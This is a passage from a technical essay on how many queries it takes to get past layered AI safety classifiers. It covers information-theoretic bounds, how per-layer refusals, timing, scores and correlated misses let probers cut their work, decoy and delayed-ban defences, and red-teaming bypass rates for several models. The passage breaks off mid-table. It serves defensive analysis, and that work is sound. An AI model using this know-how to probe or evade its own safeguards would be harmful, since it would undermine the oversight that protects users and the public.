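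Scarlett and Cevher warn that the formula needs care when the prober chooses each query based on earlier replies, because the odds that a query gets through change during the search. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidate inputs gets through. The first reply provides 0.0114 bits, and dividing the 10 unknown bits by that figure gives about 870 queries. The search actually takes about 500 on average, because each refusal leaves fewer candidates, which makes the next reply more informative. For a safe minimum, b has to be the most bits that any reply could provide at any point in the search.

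The number of unknown bits also depends on what the prober wants. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for cases where an approximate answer is good enough, and the same reasoning applies to a prober who needs only one bypass. The toy safeguard from earlier distinguishes about a million kinds of query and wrongly allows one in a thousand. A complete list of its gaps contains about 11,400 bits, but naming one gap takes only about 10. At 0.0114 bits per reply, the minimum is about a million queries for the list and about 870 for one gap, close to the 1,000 that blind guessing needs. A safeguard with long, complicated rules can therefore offer little protection against a single bypass if a small but steady share of attempts gets through.

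### Kaneko and Baldwin's formula

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, applied this kind of reasoning to language models and proposed a simpler formula. They write T for whatever the attacker wants to find out, such as whether an attack succeeds or what a hidden text contains, and I for the information about T in one reply. An attacker who accepts a chance of failure ε then needs, on their account, at least

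log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. The university where both work promotes this result as a practical tool. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* tells readers that they can predict the minimum number of queries from the bits leaked per query.

The formula does not give a valid minimum in general. Suppose T is the answer to a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely, and the reply always states the correct answer. The reply provides one bit, and one query is enough to learn T with certainty. Yet the formula gives a minimum of 10 queries for a failure rate of 0.1% and 20 for one in a million. It also fails for unreliable replies. If each reply is right 90% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits, and the formula gives a minimum of 19 queries for a failure rate of 0.1%. A majority vote over nine replies already has a failure rate below 0.1%.

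The error is in one step of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start correctly from Fano's inequality, in which the information gained must be at least the original uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty. They then show that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that the information gained must be at least log₂(1/ε). They leave out the original uncertainty and treat an upper bound on what the attacker may still not know as a lower bound on what the attacker must learn.

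For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, the version that holds is the one Scarlett and Cevher recommend for two possibilities:

queries ≥ (1 − H₂(ε)) / I

With an error-free reply this gives a minimum of one query. For K equally likely possibilities, Kaneko and Baldwin themselves derive a valid minimum:

queries ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

They then replace the numerator with log₂(1/ε), which is valid only when K is large enough. For a failure rate of 1%, K must be at least 211. The simplified formula then holds, but it can be very weak. With 200 unknown bits and the same failure rate, the valid version gives 197/I, about thirty times the 6.6/I that the simplified one gives.

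A term with log(1/ε) does belong in the theory when replies are unreliable, because a prober who wants to be surer has to repeat tests. In *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2013) studied an investigator who chooses each test based on earlier results and is penalized for a wrong conclusion. One of their lower bounds is the sum of two terms. The first is the number of unknown bits minus the remaining uncertainty, all divided by the most information a test can provide. The second grows with log(1/ε) and is divided by a measure of how sharply the best test separates two possibilities. When replies are error-free, that measure is infinite, so the second term disappears. Kaneko and Baldwin's second theorem also uses log(1/ε) correctly. It gives log₂(1/ε)/I, plus a constant, as a number of queries that is enough on average to settle a yes-or-no question by repeated testing.

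### What the experiments support

Kaneko and Baldwin also measured query counts on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. Each attack aimed to reveal a model's hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers, or recover text that the model had been trained to forget. The attacker saw either the answer alone or the answer with the model's written reasoning, numerical scores for the answer's words, or both. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries.

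When attackers saw only the answer, attacks took about a thousand queries. Showing the numerical scores reduced that to about a hundred, and showing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Elsewhere, the paper gives a different estimate, a roughly tenfold reduction from showing both the scores and the reasoning. The cap on queries adds to the uncertainty, because an attack that would have needed 5,000 queries could not be recorded as needing that many.

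To test the formula, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the query count against the estimated information per reply, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the information halves the number of queries. The fitted slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97 for attacks that adapted to earlier replies, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that did not. The paper reports no statistically significant departure from −1 among the adaptive attacks, although its table contains one, for DeepSeek-R1. One such result is about what chance would produce in around twenty fits.

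These slopes support the division by I, which the faulty and valid formulas share, but they don't test the numerator, where the error is. The flat slopes for attacks that did not adapt are also less informative than they look, because those attacks ignored the numerical scores. Showing the scores therefore raised the measured information but could not affect the number of queries.

It is also unclear what I measures when the aim is a harmful answer. Kaneko and Baldwin define success as something computed from the model's reply. Taken literally, this means that anyone who sees the answer already knows whether the attack succeeded, so seeing reasoning or scores as well adds no information about success. The differences they measured may therefore partly reflect how well their estimating software, a small trained language model, could predict success from each kind of output. A developer should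 not use these values of I in the calculation for 200 unknown bits, because information about whether one attack succeeded is different from information about where the boundary lies.

The practical finding is better supported than the theory. Attackers who saw and used more of the model's output needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many queries. The query counts apply to these models and attack methods, so red teaming is needed to measure how many queries it takes to get past a deployed cascade.

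### Prior knowledge and practice elsewhere

These calculations all count only what the attacker learns from the live system, and they start from an assumed number of unknown bits. Published policies, technical papers and the provider's documentation reduce that number before the first query. If they supply 150 of the 200 bits, learning the remaining 50 requires at least 50 queries when replies split evenly, and about 4,400 when 99.9% are refusals. Overestimating the unknown bits produces a minimum that a well-informed attacker can beat, so a developer who wants a reliable minimum should assume that the attacker already knows a lot and that each reply provides as much information as possible.

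Attackers can also practise on another system. Nelson and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers learned to evade intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for break-ins, by analysing them offline. A prober can do something similar with an openly available model and a home-made classifier, and the practice helps to the extent that this substitute safeguard makes the same mistakes as the real one. If practice raises the chance that a live attempt succeeds from 0.1% to 10%, the average number of live queries needed for a success falls from 1,000 to 10, and the developer can observe only those 10.

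## Arranging layers and refusals so that the attacker's work multiplies

If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a safeguard, a prober who guesses blindly needs about 1,000 queries. Adding a second, equally good safeguard may raise that number to a million or only to 2,000, depending on what the prober can see and whether a partial success carries over to the next attempt.

### When work multiplies and when it only adds up

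Suppose an attack has to pass two independent stages, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each stage. If the service shows only whether an attempt passed both stages, the attacker has to pass both in the same attempt, which takes about a million attempts (1,000 × 1,000) on average.

Now suppose the service shows which of the two stages blocked a query, and each stage reacts to a different part of it. The prober needs about 1,000 attempts to get one part right, keeps that part, and needs about 1,000 more for the other, or about 2,000 in total. With three such stages, a prober would need about a billion attempts if the service hid which stage blocked each query, but only about 3,000 if it showed this.

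The prober needs both advantages, so a developer who removes either one brings the number of queries back up to a million. If every change to a query affects its chances at both stages, knowing which stage blocked it doesn't help a blind search. If the parts are separate but the service shows only the joint verdict, the prober can't tell when it has one part right.

The attacker's work also multiplies only across layers that every attack has to pass. In a simple cascade, a query that the first stage clears never reaches the second. If the first stage misses one harmful query in 1,000, and the second misses one in 1,000 of those that reach it, the cascade misses about two in 1,000. An attacker then needs about 500 attempts, fewer than against either stage alone. A first stage that escalates readily reduces this problem because fewer harmful queries skip the second stage.

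The model's own refusals do multiply the attacker's work, because the model can refuse a query that the classifiers have missed. If it refuses nine in ten of those, the attacker needs 5,000 attempts instead of 500. A developer could also run both classifiers on every query and let either one refuse, which brings the number back to a million. But false alarms would then add up, to as much as 0.1% of legitimate queries if each classifier blocks 0.05%, and the service would have to pay to run the expensive one on every query.

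### A PIN checked in two halves

A flaw in home Wi-Fi routers shows how much a separate verdict can weaken a defense. Wi-Fi Protected Setup let people connect a device by typing an eight-digit PIN, often printed on the router's label. The last digit was a checksum of the other seven, so there were ten million valid PINs. Viehböck (2011), in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, assumed 1.3 seconds per attempt, so trying them all would take about 150 days.

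The router, however, checked the first four digits before the rest, so an attacker could tell from the step at which the exchange failed whether those four were right. The attacker could therefore find the first half in at most 10,000 attempts and the second half, which has three free digits, in at most 1,000. All 11,000 attempts take less than four hours. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), a public warning about the flaw, gives the original number of possible PINs as 100 million, but that includes PINs with a wrong checksum, which an informed attacker would not try.

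The router sent the same failure message in both cases. An attacker needed only to notice when it arrived.

The flaw also weakened lockouts, which some routers did not have. Viehböck calculated that with an hour's lockout after every five failed attempts, the longest attack would take 92 days. If the router had reported only whether the whole PIN was correct, it would have taken about 229 years with the same lockout.

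A change that gets a written request past one classifier may trigger another, whereas a correct digit in a PIN stays correct whatever the other digits are. Developers can make this conflict more likely by having the layers judge the same text. Cunningham and colleagues compared an older system, which had one classifier for the question and another for the answer alone, with a newer one whose single classifier read both together. Red teamers found 13 methods that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions in about 695,000 attempts on the older system, and two in 226,000 on the newer one, or about half as many per attempt. With only 15 successes in total, a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer system also used a larger model to check answers, which could explain some of the difference.

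Layered safeguards can look much stronger in tests than they are. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built one that stopped every ordinary attack on a set of dangerous requests, but an attack designed for layered safeguards succeeded on 71% of those requests.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

The figure of a million also assumes that the two stages miss attacks independently. Engineers who build backup systems have long known that this is rarely true. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied their formula for joint failures to intrusion detectors, and it works equally well for classifiers:

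P(A and B both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A is the chance that classifier A misses one particular attack, and Q_A is the average of that chance over all attacks. The covariance, cov, is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, zero if their chances of missing an attack are unrelated, and negative if each tends to catch the attacks the other misses.

Covariance is easier to interpret as a correlation, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 if two equally good classifiers always miss the same attacks. For two classifiers that each miss one attack in 1,000:

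| Correlation between misses | Joint misses per million attacks | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 between the two layers' misses, which would seem negligible in most studies, removes more than 90% of the attacker's work. It is also very hard to rule out, because a tester would need to run about 91,000 attacks to expect a single joint miss. A reader told that two layers together miss one attack in a million therefore has good reason to ask whether the vendor measured the joint rate or multiplied two separate ones.

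Layers that tend to miss the same attacks are still worth combining. Littlewood and Strigini report that when different teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs often failed on the same inputs, but several together were much more reliable than one. They also show that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack. Classifiers A and B both miss 2% of type 1 and 18% of type 2, while C misses 18% of type 1 and 2% of type 2. Each classifier misses 10% of all attacks.

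| Pair | Both miss type 1 | Both miss type 2 | Average | Attempts needed with the attacker's preferred type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% | 31 |
| A and C | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 278 |

If misses were independent, the average would be 1%, so A and C together miss fewer attacks than independent layers would. The average also understates the risk of pairing A and B, because a prober who discovers their weakness will send only type 2 attacks. Developers should therefore measure miss rates for each type of attack and compare pairs by the type each pair misses most often.

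Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such differences between the company's own classifiers. They ran an activation probe and two external classifiers, which read the text rather than the model's activations, on about 7,000 exchanges from red teaming, and compared how each ranked the exchanges by suspiciousness. The probe and the better external classifier agreed less in their rankings than the two external classifiers did, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the better external classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two external classifiers, and it used less compute.

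Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the activation probe and the external classifier make more independent errors. The evidence supports this, but it is far from showing that the errors are fully independent. Agreement between rankings is also an indirect measure, because the rankings cover all the attacks, while security depends on the few that both miss. The red teamers had not aimed these attacks at the combined probe and classifier. The researchers also chose the combination's weights on the same data they used to test it, which probably makes the result look slightly too good.

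### Refusals, response times and scores

To reveal only the layers' joint verdict, a service has to hide which layer reacted. The simplest step is to use the same refusal message for every layer. As with the Wi-Fi PIN, identical wording isn't enough if the refusal comes at different points. An attacker can tell an answer that breaks off after three sentences from an immediate refusal. To remove this difference, the developer would have to hold back every answer until the last check had finished, which would make honest users wait longer for long answers.

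Refusals can be identical across layers and still include a reason. If every layer can return the label "biology", the user can see which rule applied but not which layer refused. Someone who asks about viruses learns little from that label, and honest customers' software needs it. A label becomes dangerous mainly when only one layer can produce it.

If escalating a query adds 0.4 seconds, the service could hide the escalation by delaying all other responses by the same amount. But with 5.5% of traffic escalated, the other 94.5% of queries would wait unnecessarily. Running the later check while the model is still writing, or using slow checks only to inform later decisions, may add less delay. Facebook used slow checks this way for some of its work on spam and stolen accounts. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how the company checked 25 billion actions a day.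 Checks that had to finish before the user could continue took less than 50 milliseconds, while slower analyses took between five seconds and a day and supplied evidence for judging later actions.

Showing users the suspicion score would remove most of this extra work for the attacker. If the score falls whenever the attacker improves one part of a query, they can again solve the parts one at a time, even though the service judges them together. Honest users lose almost nothing when the service hides the score. When it refuses their question, they want to know which rule applied and how to object, and they can't learn either from a score of 0.83.

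### Silent flags and delayed bans

A service can also record a flag without revealing it. Stein and colleagues describe the contest with attackers as a cycle: an attack begins, the defender detects it and responds, and the attacker notices the response and changes methods. The defender wants to respond quickly and make the attacker take longer to notice and adapt. Facebook therefore obscured some of its responses. A suspected phisher, someone who tries to trick people into giving up their passwords, could still see the messages from the account, but the intended victims could not.

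Some software protection follows the same principle. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes protected programs that detect an analyst's tools and then quietly restart, or exit as if they had finished normally. An error message would show the analyst that the program had detected the tools.

Facebook's method works because a phishing message does no harm until it reaches somebody else. In an AI service, the person who asks also receives the harmful answer, so the service can't pretend to deliver it while withholding it. It has to refuse, answer or deceive. Silent flags are therefore best for queries that are harmless to answer individually but look suspicious as a series. The flags don't inconvenience honest users until the service acts on them, but those users can't explain a misunderstanding before the flags accumulate. Stein and colleagues don't report how much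 longer attackers took to adapt when Facebook hid its response.

Delayed bans hide which action led to the punishment. Some online game makers wait days or weeks and then ban all detected cheaters at once, so that the people who write cheating software can't easily tell which version was detected. On an AI service, a ban right after a query strongly suggests that the query caused it, but if the ban comes a week and 500 queries later, any of the 500 may be responsible, and the prober lacks about 9 bits of information (log₂ 500) about which one it was.

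Delaying a ban lets the prober keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting through, 500 more attempts give the prober a 39% chance of a bypass. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, 500 attempts give a 0.05% chance. A developer can therefore safely delay bans only if the remaining layers are strong. Facebook prioritized speed in most cases. Stein and colleagues would rather accept a false-positive rate of 2% today than wait until tomorrow for a rate of 1% if the attack grows from 1,000 users to 100,000 in the meantime. One phishing attack in their paper spread for about eight hours before the system detected it.

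### Misleading answers

The most aggressive option is to answer a detected attacker with a decoy, a harmless reply that looks like the prohibited content. Many attack programs use a second language model as a judge, which reads each reply and decides whether the attack has worked. Such a judge can recognize a refusal easily but may accept a decoy. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, worked out what follows. In their worst case, the model would answer every attack query harmfully unless the defence stepped in. The share of apparent successes that are real is then:

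m × r / [m × r + (1 − m) × d]

Here m is the chance that the defence misses a harmful answer, r the chance that the judge recognizes a real success, and d the chance that it accepts a decoy. Take 1% for m, 90% for r and 70% for d. With plain refusals, the attacker has a 60% chance of success after 100 queries and is nearly certain to succeed after 1,000. With decoys, only 1.3% of apparent successes are real, and somebody has to check them:

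| Apparent successes the attacker can check | Chance that at least one is real |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 72% |

Soosahabi and Namsani emphasize that decoys cap the attacker's chance of success however many queries the attacker sends. As the table shows, this cap holds only if the attacker can check a fixed number of replies. With or without decoys, the attacker needs an average of about 111 queries to obtain a real bypass, but decoys increase the number of plausible replies to check from one to about 78.

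How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is for the attacker to check an answer. Someone who asks for working code may be able to test it by running it, while a novice with a page of plausible chemistry may have no safe way to test it. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases where an attacker can easily verify every attempt. An attacker can also use a stricter judge, but it will reject some real successes. The six judges in their tests accepted between 43% and 98% of decoys.

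They also ran three automated attack programs against two models, with 50 harmful goals each. With plain blocking, two of the programs obtained verified harmful answers for 20% and 10% of the goals. With decoys, the rates fell to between 0 and 2% for one and to zero for the other. The third program's rate fell from 6% on one model and 16% on the other to zero on both. Much of the improvement came from programs stopping as soon as they counted a decoy as a success. The most successful program stopped after about 7 rounds with decoys, compared with about 36 without. A person who recognized the decoy could restart the program, so these results apply more to unattended programs than to a patient attacker.

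Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, tested a similar defence, in which one model rewrites each decoy until another model accepts it as harmful. Attack success fell by as much as 94 percentage points, but the results varied widely. The strongest attack they tested unfolds over several turns of conversation, and its success rate against one model fell only from 79% to 69%. Against another model, adding decoys to a filter on the model's answers reduced that attack's success rate from 8–26% to 0–2%. A different attack on the same combination still succeeded 30–41% of the time, down from 44–49%. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a variant that gives attackers vague, overlong replies so that they think they are close to success.

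Decoys can harm honest users whose questions the model wrongly refuses. Zhao and colleagues accept that decoys in every reply would confuse people, so their system produces one only when the model would otherwise refuse. They report no loss of usefulness, but they measured it on a benchmark of ordinary instructions, which doesn't show how decoys affect these users. Suppose a service receives ten million queries a day and refuses 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If 100 of those come from attackers, the other 4,900 would get replies designed to look right but be useless. A pharmacist might act on a convincing decoy about a drug instead of looking elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

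Soosahabi and Namsani did not study how decoys affect honest people, who they say may still need clear refusals. Decoys are easier to justify if the service uses them only after an account has shown a long pattern of automated probing, when it is much less likely to mistake an honest person for an attacker than it would be after a single query.

### Reasons and appeals

European law already limits some online services' use of secret penalties. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove, hide or demote a user's content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The duty also covers restrictions on a user's profile, according to *obligations for providers of hosting services* from CRC, the Bulgarian communications regulator. A social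 network that hid someone's posts from everyone else would therefore normally have to tell that person why. The Act makes an exception for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, which includes much spam.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes hosting services as those that store information provided by users at their request. A chatbot's refusal fits this definition poorly, because the service only declines to write something new and removes nothing the user has stored. A ban that cuts a customer off from saved conversations fits better, but whether a chatbot provider counts as a hosting service may depend on the feature involved.

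On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had placed a chatbot under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. This is a different category from the hosting platforms it designated the same day (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The designation requires risk assessments, measures to reduce those risks, independent audits, access to data and public reporting for ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It does not by itself appear to oblige OpenAI to explain each refusal.

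Where Article 17 does apply, it still allows some of the defences against probing. The duty to give reasons begins when the restriction takes effect, so a company can collect silent flags for a week and give its reasons when it imposes the ban. Those reasons probably don't have to include a score or the name of the classifier that was triggered. But they must be specific, and an explanation too vague for the user to contest would hardly qualify. Misleading answers are the hardest defence to reconcile with any right of appeal, because users who don't know they have been refused have no reason to complain.

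Explanations can also help the defender. Facebook taught well-meaning people who sent friend requests to many strangers how to use the site properly, and Stein and colleagues report that these users' behaviour improved substantially, though they give no figure. When fewer people break the rules by accident, fewer innocent accounts are mixed in with the suspicious ones. An appeal gives a prober another verdict to learn from, but if a person reviews each appeal and takes a day to reply, the prober gets one such verdict a day per account, compared with thousands from automatic refusals.

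## Measuring the cost of a bypass by red teaming

Most of the calculations so far assume a chance of success per attempt, such as one in 1,000. To find the real figure for a deployed safeguard, somebody has to attack it and count how many attempts succeed. Developers, government institutes and non-profit groups now do this regularly, and they report how many queries, hours of work or dollars a bypass takes. Their estimates range from $58 at the low end to thousands of hours of work at the high end, because both the safeguards and the tests differ.

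### Setting up a test

Testers start by choosing target questions that the safeguard should block. With only a few questions, luck can make a method look universal. If the pass mark is 75%, a method that works on half of the prohibited questions in a domain would pass about 14% of tests with eight randomly chosen questions, but fewer than one in 10,000 tests with 72. Anthropic used eight questions in its January 2026 tests. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, used 72 for each type of harm in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

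Testers must also decide what counts as an answer. In Anthropic's tests, language models list the key details in an unprotected model's answer and check how many of those details the attacker obtained. An answer counts if it scores at least half as high as the unprotected model's. Timm and colleagues also used language models as graders, and checked them against people's judgments of 600 responses. The graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

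The graders' false positives are unlikely to inflate the number of universal jailbreaks, because a useless method would appear to succeed on only about two of 72 questions and needs 54. Missed successes have a much larger effect. If the graders miss successes at the same rate on every question, a method has to work on about 98% of the questions to score 75% on average, so the published counts are probably too low. All the true successes in the sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the miss rate for better-protected models is unknown.

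People can also disagree about whether an answer is harmful. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after it came out, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are especially likely in cybersecurity. Anthropic notes that many of the activities it wants Fable 5 to block are also part of a security professional's daily work and differ only in context. Testers therefore need to write down beforehand which kinds of help count as harmful.

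Incentives affect who takes part and how hard they try. Anthropic ran its tests as bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. On the production system, red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. Even the maximum reward would have averaged only about $20 per hour across all participants. Skilled professionals can presumably earn more elsewhere, and a hostile government might value a bypass at far more than $35,000.

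Developers usually judge the results, and they have incentives too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies have reason to play down the severity of what researchers find, and that non-disclosure agreements keep some findings from the public. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and so has direct experience with these agreements.

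Testers often get more access than customers. OpenAI has given the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some enforcement during testing. This access makes bypasses easier to find, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need more time and effort.

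Even counting queries requires judgment. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people had joined the bounty to use the model for other purposes. This rule is sensible, but which users it counts depends on the classifier being tested, since a stricter classifier might push the same person over the 5% threshold.

### Anthropic's four systems

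Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described Anthropic's first bounty of this kind, which set ten target questions. From activity logs and a survey of participants, they estimated that red teamers spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), but warned that this may be too high because it relies on self-reported hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. In a public challenge Anthropic held in 2025, people spent over 3,700 hours and found one fully successful attack, according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*.

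In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a comparison of four systems: the oldest, which has separate classifiers; its single-classifier successor; a two-stage system that puts a smaller classifier in front of a larger one; and the production cascade. They counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate | Methods that answered all eight |
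|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 4 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0 |

The rate for the production system is about a quarter of the rate for the oldest one, and Cunningham and colleagues call its results the strongest of the four. That ranking is uncertain. The production system's one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 queries, and most of the oldest system's interval lies inside that range. The intervals are not in their paper and were calculated on the assumption that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate.

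A direct comparison gives the same impression. Red teamers found 14 serious vulnerabilities in the oldest and the production systems together, and sent 22% of the queries to the production system. If both systems had the same true rate, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the production system. The chance that no more than one did is:

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

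A gap at least this large in the production system's favour would therefore arise by chance about 15% of the time. That probability would have been about 4% if the red teamers had found nothing in the production system, so the conclusion depends heavily on one person's success. The probability would have fallen to about 2% if the campaign had been three times as long and had kept finding one vulnerability per 198,000 queries.

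There is somewhat better evidence that the three newer systems as a group are stronger than the oldest. Together they had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. If the systems were equally strong, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. The newer systems also refused less production traffic, 0.036% to 0.050% compared with 0.073% for the oldest, so their lower vulnerability rate did not come from refusing more.

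These calculations probably still understate the uncertainty. One skilled person may submit several related methods, so the finds are less independent than the formula assumes. Anthropic also changed the rules before it tested the two-stage and production systems. It stopped charging queries against participants' credits, which may have led people to send more queries and so lowered the number of finds per query. It gave out practice questions with their grading criteria, which probably made participants more effective. It also replaced four of the eight target questions, raised the rewards for universal methods and cut those for narrower ones. Nobody can tell from the published figures which of these changes mattered most.

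Finding no method that got answers to all eight questions is also weak evidence. At the oldest system's rate of four in 695,000 queries, red teamers would find about one such method on average in 198,000 queries, and none about a third of the time.

The systems rank differently by discovery time. Red teamers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four methods that got every question answered on the oldest system. The only such method on the single-classifier system took 100 hours to find. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the one in the production system took 30. By this measure the single-classifier system looks strongest, but its figure comes from one person's work.

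Cunningham and colleagues emphasize that the quickest find on the production system took longer than the quickest on any other. But the production system had only one find, and the quickest time tends to fall as the number of finds grows. If discovery times on every system followed the same exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the quickest of 13 finds would take about 2.3 hours on average, compared with 30 hours for a single find.

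The 30 hours leave out the time of everyone who failed, so they also don't measure the expected time to find a bypass. Together, the red teamers worked 1,736 hours and found one. With only one success, the true average could be anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

According to a footnote in the paper, no bounty participant found a method that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had collected 569,000 queries by then. A large number of queries from one group therefore can't rule out success by a more skilled group.

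### Expert hours on newer models

UK AISI avoids part of this problem by having its own experts attack successive models. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak that elicited help with biological misuse took about 10 minutes on the earlier model and over 7 hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the comparison isolates the difference in effort.

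The figure compares two tests, with no estimate of how much the time would vary if other experts repeated them. The experts may also have become more skilled between the tests, in which case the figure understates how much the safeguards improved. UK AISI cautions that it measured whether the model complied, not whether the answers were accurate or a novice could use them. It had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

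The time needed to jailbreak a model can depend almost as much on the type of harm as on the model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Readers can therefore infer little about a model's protection against fraud or harassment from the vendor's figure for biology.

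Results from 2026 show no steady rise in expert hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work, and a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Six hours is close to the earlier result of over seven, but the earlier result concerned biology rather than cybersecurity.

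OpenAI released the next generation, GPT-5.6, in July. According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI mitigated the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 produced a more favourable result. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks. When testers find nothing in N independent attempts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. Here that means fewer than 0.03 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts, or an average of at least 330 hours for each one. However, even at the rate at which red teamers found methods that answered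 all eight questions on Anthropic's oldest system, 100,000 attempts would more likely than not find none.

Anthropic also reported an automated test in which attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Claude Opus 4.8. A difference that large is much easier to establish than one between a single rare find and none. The company noted that most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, so the rates may not carry over to realistic attacks.

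OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A method had to obtain prohibited help without making the model much less capable. The testers received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguard. Such feedback makes an attack easier, so their failure is stronger evidence for the safeguard than the same failure with ordinary access. However, OpenAI gives neither the hours nor the number of queries the firms used, so the result can't provide a limit like the one for Fable 5.

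OpenAI's own searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations. Its staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. One measured portion of this automated work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6.

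The two totals do not show that OpenAI tested the newer model less. The figure for Astra covers only part of the work and excludes the attacking models' computation. OpenAI also says its attack software has become more efficient. More importantly, OpenAI does not report how many bypasses it found in either case, so the totals can't be used to calculate the effort needed to find one.

### Putting a price on a bypass

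Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of a bypass in dollars. In July 2026 they tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and another 500 selected by an experienced red teamer. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the questions about one type of harm.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
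|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
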